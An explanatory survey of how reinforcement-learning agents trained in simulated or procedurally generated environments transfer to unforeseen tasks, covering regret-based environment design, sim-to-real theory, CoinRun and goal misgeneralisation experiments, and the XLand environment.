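# Transfer from training in artificial environments to unforeseen tasks

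## What counts as an unforeseen task

In machine learning, transfer is the carry-over of what a system has learned on one set of tasks to its performance on another. It matters in practice for agents, programs that pursue a goal by acting step by step, because developers often train them in an artificial environment rather than where they will work. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reasons: the learning methods need a great many attempts, and a half-trained agent may not be safe to deploy. The environment may be a game with program-generated levels, a physics simulator, a mock web shop with invented customers, or a contest between copies of the agent. Later the agent meets tasks that nobody had in mind when building that environment. How much its training helps depends partly on how the new tasks differ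 from the old ones, and they can differ in largely unrelated ways.

### Training in a built world

An environment is a world that an agent acts in. It has states (the situation at a given moment), actions the agent can take, rules for how each action changes the state, and a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. The agent usually receives only part of the state, called its observation.

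An invented example is a wheeled robot that delivers parcels in office buildings and so far exists only in a simulator. At each step it receives sixteen distance readings, its battery level and the direction of the addressee's office. It can drive forward, turn left, turn right or put the parcel down. It earns 1 point for putting the parcel down at the right door and loses 0.01 points per second and 0.5 points per collision, so a 40-second delivery without collisions is worth 0.6 points. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In practice, the policy is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The robot's moves are mostly random at first, and after each batch of attempts an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make moves that led to more reward more likely.

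If the simulator contained only one building, the policy could earn full reward by memorising one route. So the developers write a program that generates floor plans, a technique called procedural generation. Each plan is a level, one concrete instance of the environment. Suppose the program generates buildings with 5 to 20 rooms, floors with a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1, and parcels weighing up to 5 kilograms. The resulting tasks and their frequencies make up the training distribution.

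Kirk and colleagues describe this arrangement using a context *c*, which may be a random seed or a list of settings. The context determines everything about a level and stays constant throughout an attempt. Developers draw *c* from a set C_train for training and a set C_test for testing. They want a policy with a high average return (total reward per attempt) over C_test, but they can train it only on C_train.

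Developers can use domain randomisation, which randomly varies properties of the simulator such as friction, lighting or wheel size, so that the policy cannot depend on any one setting. A curriculum sets the order of levels, for instance small buildings first, either by a plan written in advance or by an algorithm that tracks the robot's progress. Self-play is useful when other agents matter. If two robots compete for one lift, the rival can be a current or past copy of the same policy, so the training distribution changes as the policy improves, without anyone designing a new building.

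### Five distances between training and use

A task can lie outside an agent's training in at least five ways:

1. It is a new level from the same generator.
2. It is a level outside the generator's range.
3. It has a new goal or new rules.
4. It has a new interface, with other observations and actions.
5. It takes place in the real world.

For the robot, a new level is a twelve-room floor plan that the program happened not to generate during training. Every quantity is within the range seen in training, so a robot that fails here has probably memorised its training buildings. Some new levels, however, combine familiar values in unfamiliar ways. If slippery floors always came with light parcels during training, a heavy parcel on a slippery floor is a new combination. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and place it between ordinary new levels and levels with values outside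 the training range.

A building with sixty rooms is outside the training range, and so is a floor with friction 0.2, or a revolving door if the generator produced only hinged ones. Kirk and colleagues expect the revolving door to be the hardest of these. Room counts and friction values have an order, so a policy might continue a trend, but kinds of object have no such order. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle wholly unseen values correctly by itself. It needs an addition, such as prior knowledge, assumptions about how levels vary, or a way to adapt during the task.

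Goals and rules can change while the building stays the same. The office manager may want the robot to collect empty boxes instead of delivering full ones, or the doors may start to lock behind it. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new rules, which change how the world responds to each action, from new goals, which don't. The robot can discover a locked door by running into it, but it may encounter nothing that reveals the manager now wants empty boxes. Unless the new goal reaches the policy through its observations, the robot will keep delivering parcels. The paper also treats two sets of rules as the same for an agent if nothing the agent could do would lead to different observations or feedback under them, even if the underlying code differs.

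A new interface can stop an agent from working at all. Suppose the robot's successor has a gripper, and a camera instead of distance sensors. The building, parcels and goal are unchanged, but a network with sixteen inputs for distances cannot take an image and has no output that closes a gripper. Kirk and colleagues leave such changes out of their notation by assuming a fixed set of actions. Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgriManager*, a benchmark of simulated farming, that a language model that reads its observations, permitted actions and objective as text can at least run when any of them changes, though it may not act well.

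In a real building many things change together, and nobody has a list of them. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible changes by the part of the interaction they affect: the starting state, how a state produces an observation, how the policy is executed, how the world responds, and the reward. A real office could alter all five. Someone could leave the robot facing a wall. Dust could settle on its sensors. The onboard chip could round the network's parameters more coarsely than the training computers did, so that the same policy chooses slightly different actions. A wheel could be worn. The office also has no automatic score for deliveries, so somebody has to decide what counts as a successful one and check for it. Domain randomisation trains the robot in varied simulated buildings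 because a wide enough spread may bring the real one closer to what it has practised. For a software agent, the corresponding step is from the mock shop to a live one with paying customers.

The list is only roughly ordered by difficulty. A real corridor that closely resembles the simulator may give the robot less trouble than a simulated building of sixty rooms. Wibowo and colleagues stress that strong performance under one kind of change does not establish robustness to the others. Psychologists make a coarser distinction between near transfer, to tasks that closely resemble the practised ones, and far transfer, to tasks that do not. Transfer to a new floor plan is clearly near. For larger changes, people use the terms differently, so it is safer to state what changed.

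### How much the agent may learn on the way

In zero-shot transfer, the developers put the robot in the sixty-room building and record its score with no further training. The robot may still adapt during the attempt if its network has a memory. For example, after skidding twice on a polished floor, it may brake earlier at the third corner, even though none of its parameters has changed. It is no longer zero-shot transfer if the developers continue reinforcement learning in the new building, which changes the parameters, and measure the score afterwards.

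Authors disagree on what to call the middle case. Kirk and colleagues count improvement within a single attempt as part of zero-shot performance. Wibowo and colleagues class any use of experience gathered after the change as adaptation, even when the parameters stay fixed. The same result can therefore be called zero-shot performance in one paper and adaptation in another, so readers have to check how much experience of the new task the agent had before the score counted and whether its parameters changed.

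The distinction also matters in practice. Where mistakes have serious consequences, people may want to inspect a policy before they let it act, and Kirk and colleagues observe that they would probably have to inspect it again after every update. Even an agent that will keep learning after deployment has to perform acceptably from the start.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot delivers 90 per cent of parcels in its training buildings and 60 per cent in a new one. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap:

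gap = (average return on training levels) − (average return on test levels)

The gap here is 30 percentage points, counting deliveries instead of points. Researchers often report this figure, but it can mislead. A robot that moves at random might deliver 2 per cent of parcels in both places, which gives it a gap of zero. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap only to supplement the test score. The gap can also shrink because the test happened to be easy.

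The 60 per cent does not show transfer either. Perhaps most offices in the new building lie along one wall, and a ten-line program that follows the wall delivers 55 per cent. Transfer is a claim about what the training contributed, so the quantity of interest is

transfer = (score on the new task after the training) − (score on the same task without it)

and the second term has to come from somewhere. One candidate is the same network before training. It is indispensable for language models, which arrive with a good deal of ability from the text they have already learned from. Gui and colleagues, for instance, set their trained models beside the same model untrained, beside a fixed set of agronomic rules, and beside a policy that does nothing at all. The last of these is a humbling comparison, because a trained policy that scores below it has done worse than abstaining. Negative results of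 this kind are possible at any distance.

Comparing agents that were trained differently can show whether a particular feature of the training helped, which is a narrower question than whether training helped at all, and often a more interesting one. If one robot practises on ten thousand floor plans and another makes the same number of attempts on a single plan, and both then complete 60 per cent of their deliveries in a new building, practice may have helped, but variety added nothing. When the test allows further training, the natural comparison is with an agent that starts from scratch and gets the same amount of training during the test. The pretrained robot may be ahead after an hour but not after a week, and whether that counts as useful transfer depends on how much an hour of bad deliveries matters.

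High scores alone are also unreliable evidence of general ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is good evidence of general ability in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would help with other tasks. A machine's skill may instead come from knowledge its designers built in or from a large amount of practice. He imagines a program that stores a suitable action for each of a vast number of situations and handles a new one by looking up the nearest match. With unlimited training data, this program could master any video game, but it would be almost useless outside the situations it had stored.

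### Every test is a stand-in

Researchers test how an agent copes with new tasks by keeping some tasks out of training. These held-out tasks are new to the agent, but somebody wrote them or wrote the program that generated them. Chollet separates two abilities that are often both called "generalisation": handling situations new to the agent, and handling situations new to both the agent and its developers. Only the second concerns the unforeseen, and most test designs measure the first. On his account, success on unseen levels from a known generator shows only that the agent can handle variation its developers anticipated. The developers knew the range of levels, chose the network and sensors with that range in mind, and could generate as many more training levels as they liked.

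Even a careful researcher must think of a task before putting it in a test. Researchers can, however, further separate the people who write the test from those who build the agent. Chollet asks for tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. Outsiders can write the test, write it after training has ended, and keep it secret. Each of these measures helps only partly. The outsiders still choose tasks that a computer can run and score. Once they publish the tasks, the next team of developers has seen them. It is also hard to be sure that a language model's training text did not already include something much like the test.

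A situation can also be partly foreseen. The robot's builders expected people in the corridors and put some in the simulator. They did not think of a fire drill, in which everyone walks towards the robot at once and the doors it relies on swing shut. They had foreseen the parts of that situation but not the combination. A held-out test can sample new combinations of known parts quite well, but it gives much weaker evidence about parts that nobody listed. Using a test result to predict performance on unforeseen tasks therefore requires a judgement that the test and the tasks are alike in the respects that matter. Kirk and colleagues doubt that a single general measure could replace that judgement, because a change that improves generalisation in some settings may harm it in others.

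### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single study design tests transfer to unforeseen tasks directly, so the evidence has to come from several. Mathematicians can prove what holds for every environment that meets stated assumptions, and that certain guarantees are impossible, but only observation can show whether a given office building meets those assumptions. Experiments in generated worlds provide the best evidence about causes, because the experimenter can change one feature of training and keep the rest constant, but they mostly test tasks similar to the training tasks. Comparisons of automatic curricula use the same control to isolate the effect of choosing which levels to train on. Studies of self-play show which skills competition produces and whether those skills still work with unfamiliar players.

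Robot trials directly test transfer from the simulator to the physical world, but usually on a few tasks and with far fewer attempts. Work on language-model agents can test changes of interface that would stop an older policy from working, but it is uncertain what the model could do beforehand. Deployed systems meet tasks that nobody foresaw, but there is no control group and often no count of the tasks that went smoothly. Research on human practice, and on play in children and animals, covers learners who clearly cope with novelty. It can show how far their learning transfers and suggest what to look for in machines, though machines may learn differently in ways that matter for transfer.

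## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

A proof about transfer needs a precise description of the environments the agent might face. Theorists usually describe a family of environments that share their observations and actions but differ in some parameters, such as the positions of walls or the friction of a floor. The developers know the family, but not which member of it the agent will face. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls this an underspecified environment. Below, θ is one setting of the parameters, which defines one level, and U(π, θ) is the expected total reward of a policy π on that level.

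### Three rules for choosing a policy

A policy that does very well on one level often does badly on another, so developers need a rule for trading off performance across levels. Dennis and colleagues connect three common training methods to three rules from decision theory for choosing between options whose outcomes have no known probabilities.

- The average rule selects the policy with the highest average U(π, θ) over the training distribution. Ordinary domain randomisation follows this rule, usually with every setting equally likely.
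- The worst-case rule selects the policy whose lowest U(π, θ) is highest.
- The regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret(π, θ) = (the highest U that any policy achieves on θ) − U(π, θ).

Suppose a family of levels includes open rooms, mazes, and levels whose goal lies behind a solid wall. In training, 90 per cent of levels are open rooms, 5 per cent are mazes, and 5 per cent have the goal behind a wall. Developers can choose a policy that heads straight for the goal ("shortcut"), one that explores systematically ("search"), or one that moves slowly ("cautious"). The figures are invented.

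| Policy | Open room | Maze | Unsolvable level | Average | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Search | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.285 | 0 | 0.7 |

Shortcut fails in every maze, but the average rule still favours it because mazes are rare in training. The rule would favour search if mazes were more than half as common as open rooms. The choice therefore depends on frequencies that the developers set, perhaps without much thought, and that may be quite different where the agent is used.

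The worst-case rule cannot separate the policies, since all three score 0 on the unsolvable level. Without that level, it would favour search, which has a worst score of 0.6. Unsolvable levels also cause a practical problem in training. If an algorithm builds levels only to lower the agent's score, it can do so most easily by walling off the goal, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from.

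Using regret removes this difficulty. No policy can score above 0 on the unsolvable level, so every policy has zero regret there. In the maze, shortcut falls 0.6 short of the best available score. Search's largest regret is only 0.3, in the open room, so the regret rule selects search. This choice limits the largest shortfall but can lower the average score. If the agent later meets the same mixture of levels as in training, search will earn 0.66 on average, whereas shortcut would have earned 0.90.

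Search has the smallest worst regret only if the developers must commit to one of the three policies. An agent that used the shortcut policy in a random third of its attempts and search in the rest would have an expected regret of 0.2 on both solvable levels. But it would fail in a third of all mazes, so a smaller worst regret does not always mean more reliable success.

Suppose there is also a level that the developers did not imagine, a room with a thin glass floor. Shortcut and search break the floor and score 0, while cautious scores 1.0. The developers' table has no column for this level, so their choice stays the same, and either policy they might choose fails on a level where full marks were possible. If they had included the glass floor in the family, the worst regret of shortcut and of search would have risen to 1.0, and the regret rule would have selected cautious, at 0.7. One could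 just as easily invent an outside level that favours shortcut. None of the rules guarantees anything about performance on levels outside the family. A policy may still do well on them, but concluding that it will requires a test or a further assumption about how they resemble the levels inside.

The rules in the table are more alike than they appear. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for a finite problem and policies that do not randomise, following almost any sensible ranking of policies amounts to maximising a weighted average of results over levels, provided the weights may depend on the policy. By "sensible" they mean mainly that the ranking never prefers a policy whose best result is below another policy's worst. Choosing a decision rule is therefore much the same as choosing which levels to train on.

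### When minimising regret guarantees success

The main argument for the regret rule is a theorem about tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Dennis and colleagues assume that every achievable reward counts as one or the other, and that any success earns more than any failure. The rewards within each class must also differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Finally, some single policy must succeed on every level where success is possible. Under these conditions, any policy that minimises worst-case regret also succeeds on every such level.

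To prove this, let C be the distance between the classes, and consider a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. On a solvable level, this policy and the best policy for that level both succeed, so their returns differ by less than C. On an unsolvable level, both fail, and their returns again differ by less than C. The first policy's worst regret is therefore below C. A policy that fails on even one solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot have the smallest worst regret.

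The other rules have no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a policy scores 100 on one level and −1 on another, where success is impossible, while a useless policy scores 0 on both. The worst-case rule selects the useless policy. In another example, a dependable policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while five riskier policies each average 80 when the levels are equally likely. The average rule therefore selects a riskier policy over the one that was certain to succeed. Reweighting the levels does not change this, because under any weights at least one of the riskier policies averages 80 or more.

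The result depends on these conditions, and the table above violates them because the cautious policy's score of 0.3 makes it impossible to divide the scores into two compact classes far enough apart. Without that policy the conditions hold, since successes range from 0.6 to 1.0 and failures all score 0. They fail again if the agent may mix policies at random, because its expected score can then fall between the classes. There may also be no single successful policy. Suppose the agent must choose between two identical doors, and the wrong one locks behind it. Each arrangement of the doors is solvable, but no policy can be sure of solving both.

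A larger difficulty is getting a policy that minimises worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues propose PAIRED, in which one network generates levels that a second agent can solve and the agent in training cannot. They prove that the trained agent minimises worst-case regret under two conditions. The three networks must reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could gain by changing its behaviour alone, and the level generator and the second agent must also be unable to gain by changing together. If only the first condition holds, they prove just that the trained agent does at least as well as the second agent on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the second agent never learned to handle mazes.

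Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach the equilibrium. The original proof treats the agent's possible policies as rows in a finite table of payoffs. In practice the players are neural networks whose parameters change in small steps, and for such games the minimax theorem behind the proof does not hold in general.

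Monette and colleagues' method fixes a finite list of levels in advance. An adversary sets only the probability of each level, with a bonus for spreading the probabilities out, and it learns much faster than the agent. Given bounded rewards, a suitably smooth network and an agent that gives every action some minimum probability, they prove that at some point in training the agent comes arbitrarily close to a policy that no small adjustment would improve. This improves on a guarantee that holds only if training converges, but it is local, so a very different and much better policy may exist. It also covers only the levels on the list. For large level spaces, they recommend a version that departs from the theory by replacing low-scoring levels during training. Regret is also difficult to use, because calculating it normally requires the best policy for each level, and it can stay high on levels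 where the agent has nothing left to learn.

### How far a simulator-trained policy can fall short

Domain randomisation uses the average rule, so one might expect it to fail wherever the real world is an unusual member of the family. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that the loss is limited under certain conditions. They measure the gap between simulator and reality as

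gap(π) = (best achievable return in the real world) − (return of π in the real world)

This is the policy's regret on one particular level, the real one, and not the generalisation gap.

Their most important assumption is that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real world exactly. They also assume that the agent observes the full state, though not the simulator's hidden settings. In every simulated world, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other within D steps on average, which in effect means it can recover from any mistake. Training must find the policy with the highest average return over equally likely worlds, and the policy must be able to remember what has happened during the attempt.

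For M possible worlds and an attempt of H steps, the bound has the form

gap ≤ constant × D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

With at most one point of reward per step, the gap cannot exceed H. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H, so the average loss per step shrinks as the attempt gets longer. If every two worlds differ noticeably in how they respond to at least one action in one state, the gap grows much more slowly, with powers of the logarithm of H. Chen and colleagues also show that the square root is unavoidable in general, because for any policy there is a family of worlds on which the gap is at least of the order of √(DMH).

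The theorem is informative mainly for long attempts. In a hypothetical case with ten possible worlds and D = 10, taking the unknown constant as 1 and ignoring the logarithm, the bound for an attempt of 10,000 steps is about 31,600. That is more than three times the largest possible gap, so it rules out nothing. At 10 million steps the bound is 1 million, a tenth of the largest possible gap. The theorem explains how randomisation can work without any training in the real world, but it can't be used to predict how a robot will do in its first minute.

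Memory makes the result possible. Suppose a simulator contains two versions of a delivery robot, with the motor cables connected correctly in one and reversed in the other. The robot earns a point for each of 1,000 correct turns, and its sensors do not show how the cables are connected. A policy without memory has to choose every turn in the same way, so its expected score is at most 500 points in at least one version. A policy with memory can record which way the robot moves on the first turn and make every later turn correctly, so it loses at most one point.

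For worlds that are distinct enough, Chen and colleagues construct a policy of this kind in their proof. It first visits the states that best tell the worlds apart, discards the worlds that do not fit what it observes, and then acts as well as possible in the one that remains. Suppose this policy's gap is at most C in each of the M worlds. The policy from domain randomisation has the best average return, so its gaps average at most C. No gap can be negative, so its gap in any single world, including the real one, is at most M × C. This proves that the trained policy cannot do much worse than the constructed one, but not that it experiments and eliminates worlds in the same way.

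The guarantee disappears if mistakes can be permanent. A robot that discovers the cable fault by driving down a staircase learns which world it is in too late to benefit, and Chen and colleagues show that the gap can then be of the same order as H. For an infinite family, such as one in which friction varies continuously, they also require that worlds close to the real one give the policy similar returns and that random sampling has a reasonable chance of drawing such a world. The bound grows as that chance shrinks, which is a reason not to randomise over ranges far wider than necessary.

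### Fitting the randomisation to real data

Developers who already have recordings from the real system can use them to choose what to randomise. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a method that does this before training begins. Each recording consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters, choosing the centre and spread that make the recorded transitions most probable. The policy then trains in simulated worlds whose parameters are drawn from this distribution instead of from uniform ranges.

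The paper proves that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution closes in on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. The proof again assumes that the real world belongs to the simulated family. It also assumes that the simulator responds smoothly to changes in its parameters, that the possible parameter values lie within known limits, and that the recordings contain enough information to distinguish the true parameters from every alternative. These theorems cover the accuracy of the fit but not the performance of the resulting policy. The bound by Chen and colleagues for infinite families suggests why a good fit should help performance, since it makes worlds close to the real one more likely to appear in training.

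Fickinger and colleagues also consider what happens when the assumptions fail. If all the recordings come from a robot driving slowly on dry floors, they may contain no information about when its wheels begin to slip. The fit approaches a set of parameter values that all give the same results in the recorded situations, and more recordings of the same kind cannot narrow that set. If no simulator in the family matches the real world, the method still finds the settings that best explain the data, but no settings are correct. In both cases, a good fit to the recordings does not establish that the simulator will be right about situations they do not contain.

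### How limited practice hides part of a task

Even when new levels come from the same generator as the training levels, the policy that does best in training may not do best on the new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours the map. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows would have been the better policy, although it was worse in every training zoo.

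The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the robot technically observes everything it needs, but it is uncertain how to read an unfamiliar map. Ghosh and colleagues show that this uncertainty has the same effect as a hidden part of the environment. They model it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an environment whose full state the agent cannot see, and call this model the epistemic POMDP. At the start of each attempt, one world is drawn at random from all those consistent with the training levels, weighted by how plausible each is given the evidence. The agent then acts in that world without being told which it is.

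Formally, let P(M) be a prior distribution over worlds M, and let D now stand for the evidence from training. The return in the epistemic POMDP is

J(π) = average of J_M(π) over worlds M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in world M. If the true world really does come from the prior, this equals the expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best for new levels. That condition takes the place of the requirement, in the work on simulators, that the real world belong to the family. A prior that gives no probability to the true world supports no such conclusion.

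In a small experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and lost a point for every wrong guess until it found the right label. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is ideal for familiar pictures, but when its answer for a new picture was wrong, the agent repeated it indefinitely. Versions that guessed at random after an error, or tried the labels in order of confidence, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

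A simple example shows the value of memory. Suppose only two labels are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that remembers its guesses tries the more likely label first, switches if it is wrong, and loses 0.2 points on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each label with a chance proportional to the square root of its probability. It therefore picks the more likely label two-thirds of the time and loses 0.8 points on average. In a fifth of cases, an agent that always repeats the more likely label never finishes.

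The paper generalises these examples. The best policy for new levels usually needs memory, and without memory it may need randomness. It may even take actions, such as looking through the windows, that are inferior in every world consistent with the training. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not generally solve the problem, because an agent should act decisively where its training shows which action is best and hedge only where it does not. The problem disappears if one policy is best in every world that remains possible, but not if it is best in only most of them.

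To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels from each of four games in Procgen, a collection of program-generated games. The combined policy scored higher on new levels than a standard algorithm in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, the standard agent ended up worse on new mazes than before training, while the combined policy avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate all the worlds that remain possible. An ensemble without the links also beat the standard algorithm, though by a smaller margin, so part of the gain probably comes from simply combining policies.

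### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no training method can be better than another in general, which would make the search for methods that transfer look hopeless. The theorems most relevant here concern supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with the example of a person who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible sequences. Any method is right every day in one sequence, wrong on one day in three sequences, wrong on two days in another three, and wrong every day in the last, so averaged over all eight, every method is wrong half the time.

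The result depends on counting all sequences equally. Under that weighting, even two thousand tasty breakfasts are no evidence about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore object that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that nobody has justified it as a description of the world. Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, argued that without assumptions nobody can prove one method better than another. He did not claim that all methods do equally well in practice.

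A weaker conclusion holds without the equal weighting. Every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that for any learning algorithm, there is a task with a perfect solution on which the algorithm has at least a one in ten chance of giving an answer with an error rate of 10 per cent or more. A learner therefore succeeds only where its built-in biases suit the task.

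Researchers disagree about how much has to be built in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that a general preference for simple explanations is enough if the environment has some structure, which nobody has to specify in advance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms need both data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user considers possible. In their view, the user can justify the algorithm relative to that model without first showing that the universe as a whole favours learning.

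The family of environments plays a similar role for an agent trained in artificial worlds, so the theorems do not show that such training fails to transfer, or that all training methods are equally good for the tasks people actually have. They rule out a method that prepares an agent for every conceivable task, so any guarantee must assume something about how the new tasks relate to the old ones.

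## Experiments with new levels, goals and games in generated worlds

Proven mathematical guarantees apply to new levels only if those levels belong to a family that the training covered. When a program generates a game's levels, researchers can ensure that this condition holds. They can also break it by moving an object, writing a new goal or changing what happens when two objects meet.

### How many levels an agent needs

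Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels an agent must practise on before it copes with new ones. They built CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. With enough training levels and time, standard algorithms learn to play the whole game almost perfectly, so the game's difficulty cannot explain why an agent fails on new levels.

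Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents. Eight practised on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth played a newly generated level at every attempt, about 2 million in all. Every agent practised for 256 million steps, so those with small sets repeated the same levels more often. All nine then played unseen levels from the same generator, with no further training. The researchers ran the experiment five times with new training sets.

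Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, scoring much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best in the test. Good performance on new levels thus required far more training levels than earlier work on transfer had used. Every agent had the same amount of practice, so the difference came from the variety of levels.

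A harder version of the game, with several coins scattered over larger levels, gave a similar result after 2 billion training steps. Agents trained on up to about 4,000 levels overfitted. Beyond a certain number, extra levels also raised the agents' scores on the training levels, which is unusual in machine learning because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels. With a larger set, an agent is more likely to learn skills that work on many levels, including the ones it trains on.

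Changes to the network and the training method also helped. Larger networks did better on new levels at every training set size. With only 500 training levels, agents improved when the researchers penalised large parameter values or covered random patches of the screen with colour, a technique close to domain randomisation. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these, although the agents in that comparison also trained for twice as long as most of the others. This benefit is consistent with a later argument by Ghosh and colleagues that a policy without memory may need some randomness on new levels. Combining several of the other techniques worked only slightly better than using one, so they may all address the same weakness.

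CoinRun later became part of Procgen, the collection of program-generated games that Ghosh and colleagues used. Its games all resemble arcade games, and the agent sees only the screen. Researchers use the collection to measure how much practice an agent needs and how well it then plays new levels from the same generators.

### Moving the coin

In the CoinRun tests, the coin was at the far right of the new levels too, so an agent that had learned to run right and avoid obstacles would have scored as well as one that had learned to look for coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguished the two by training agents on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right end, then testing them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally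 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead. The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes in the test. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over fixed rules of behaviour that have no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the test and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The definition does not identify which mistaken goal the agent is pursuing. In CoinRun, the agents might have been heading for a tall wall or simply moving right, and it took further experiments to favour the second explanation.

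Generating more levels with the coin at the right end would not have solved the problem. If neither ever hits an obstacle, a policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the right end both collect the full 10 points on every training level. The reward therefore does not favor either policy, whether there are a hundred levels or a hundred million. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for its network to learn, and running right appears to be easier than finding a coin. The reward can favor one policy only if training includes levels on which the two earn different numbers of points.

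When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test, and larger shares helped further. In this training, a policy that always runs to the right would average 9.8 points if it missed every moved coin, against 10 for a policy that goes to the coin. The difference is small, but the training algorithm can use it to favour the second policy. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training collected it in the test more often than a policy that could not see coins would have by accident, so they had not ignored it completely.

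In a maze game, the same remedy worked less well. Agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large. This may be because the corner remains a good guess when the cheese is always near it, whereas a moved coin in CoinRun could be anywhere.

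Training can also leave the right behaviour unclear. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. The training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so the agents' choice reflects a bias of the network or the algorithm. Developers who wanted the agents to seek lines would have had to include lines of other colours in the training.

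Agents can also learn to pursue a useful step towards the real goal as if it were the goal itself. In a game with keys and chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

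These failures occur despite varied training and may even require it. An agent trained on few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail on new levels, whereas the agents in these experiments had become good at navigating. Langosco and colleagues consider such failures potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach much worse situations than an incompetent one would.

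### XLand: a world in which the agent can read its goal

The CoinRun agents had to infer their goal from reward. To give an agent new goals after training, developers need a way to tell it what those goals are. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, using XLand, a three-dimensional simulated environment built at the AI company DeepMind. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and, usually, other players.

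A program generates the world from tiles at different heights, connected by ramps, and scatters movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours over it. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for 5 seconds, and the other removes an object or another player for 3 seconds, then returns it to its starting position.

The game gives each player a goal, which consists of simple conditions that are either true or false at any moment. Four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) apply to players, objects and coloured floors, and they yield 212 basic conditions. Goals join these with "and", "or" and "not". For example:

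(I hold a purple sphere and I am near a yellow cube) or (I see the opponent)

This goal offers two options, and satisfying either is enough. Writing φ for a condition that equals 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward in state s is

r(s) = the maximum over options of (the minimum of φ(s) over the conditions in that option)

The player earns 1 point for every step on which at least one option is completely satisfied. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so no score can exceed 900. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives its goal in coded form, but it can't see the other players' goals or its own reward.

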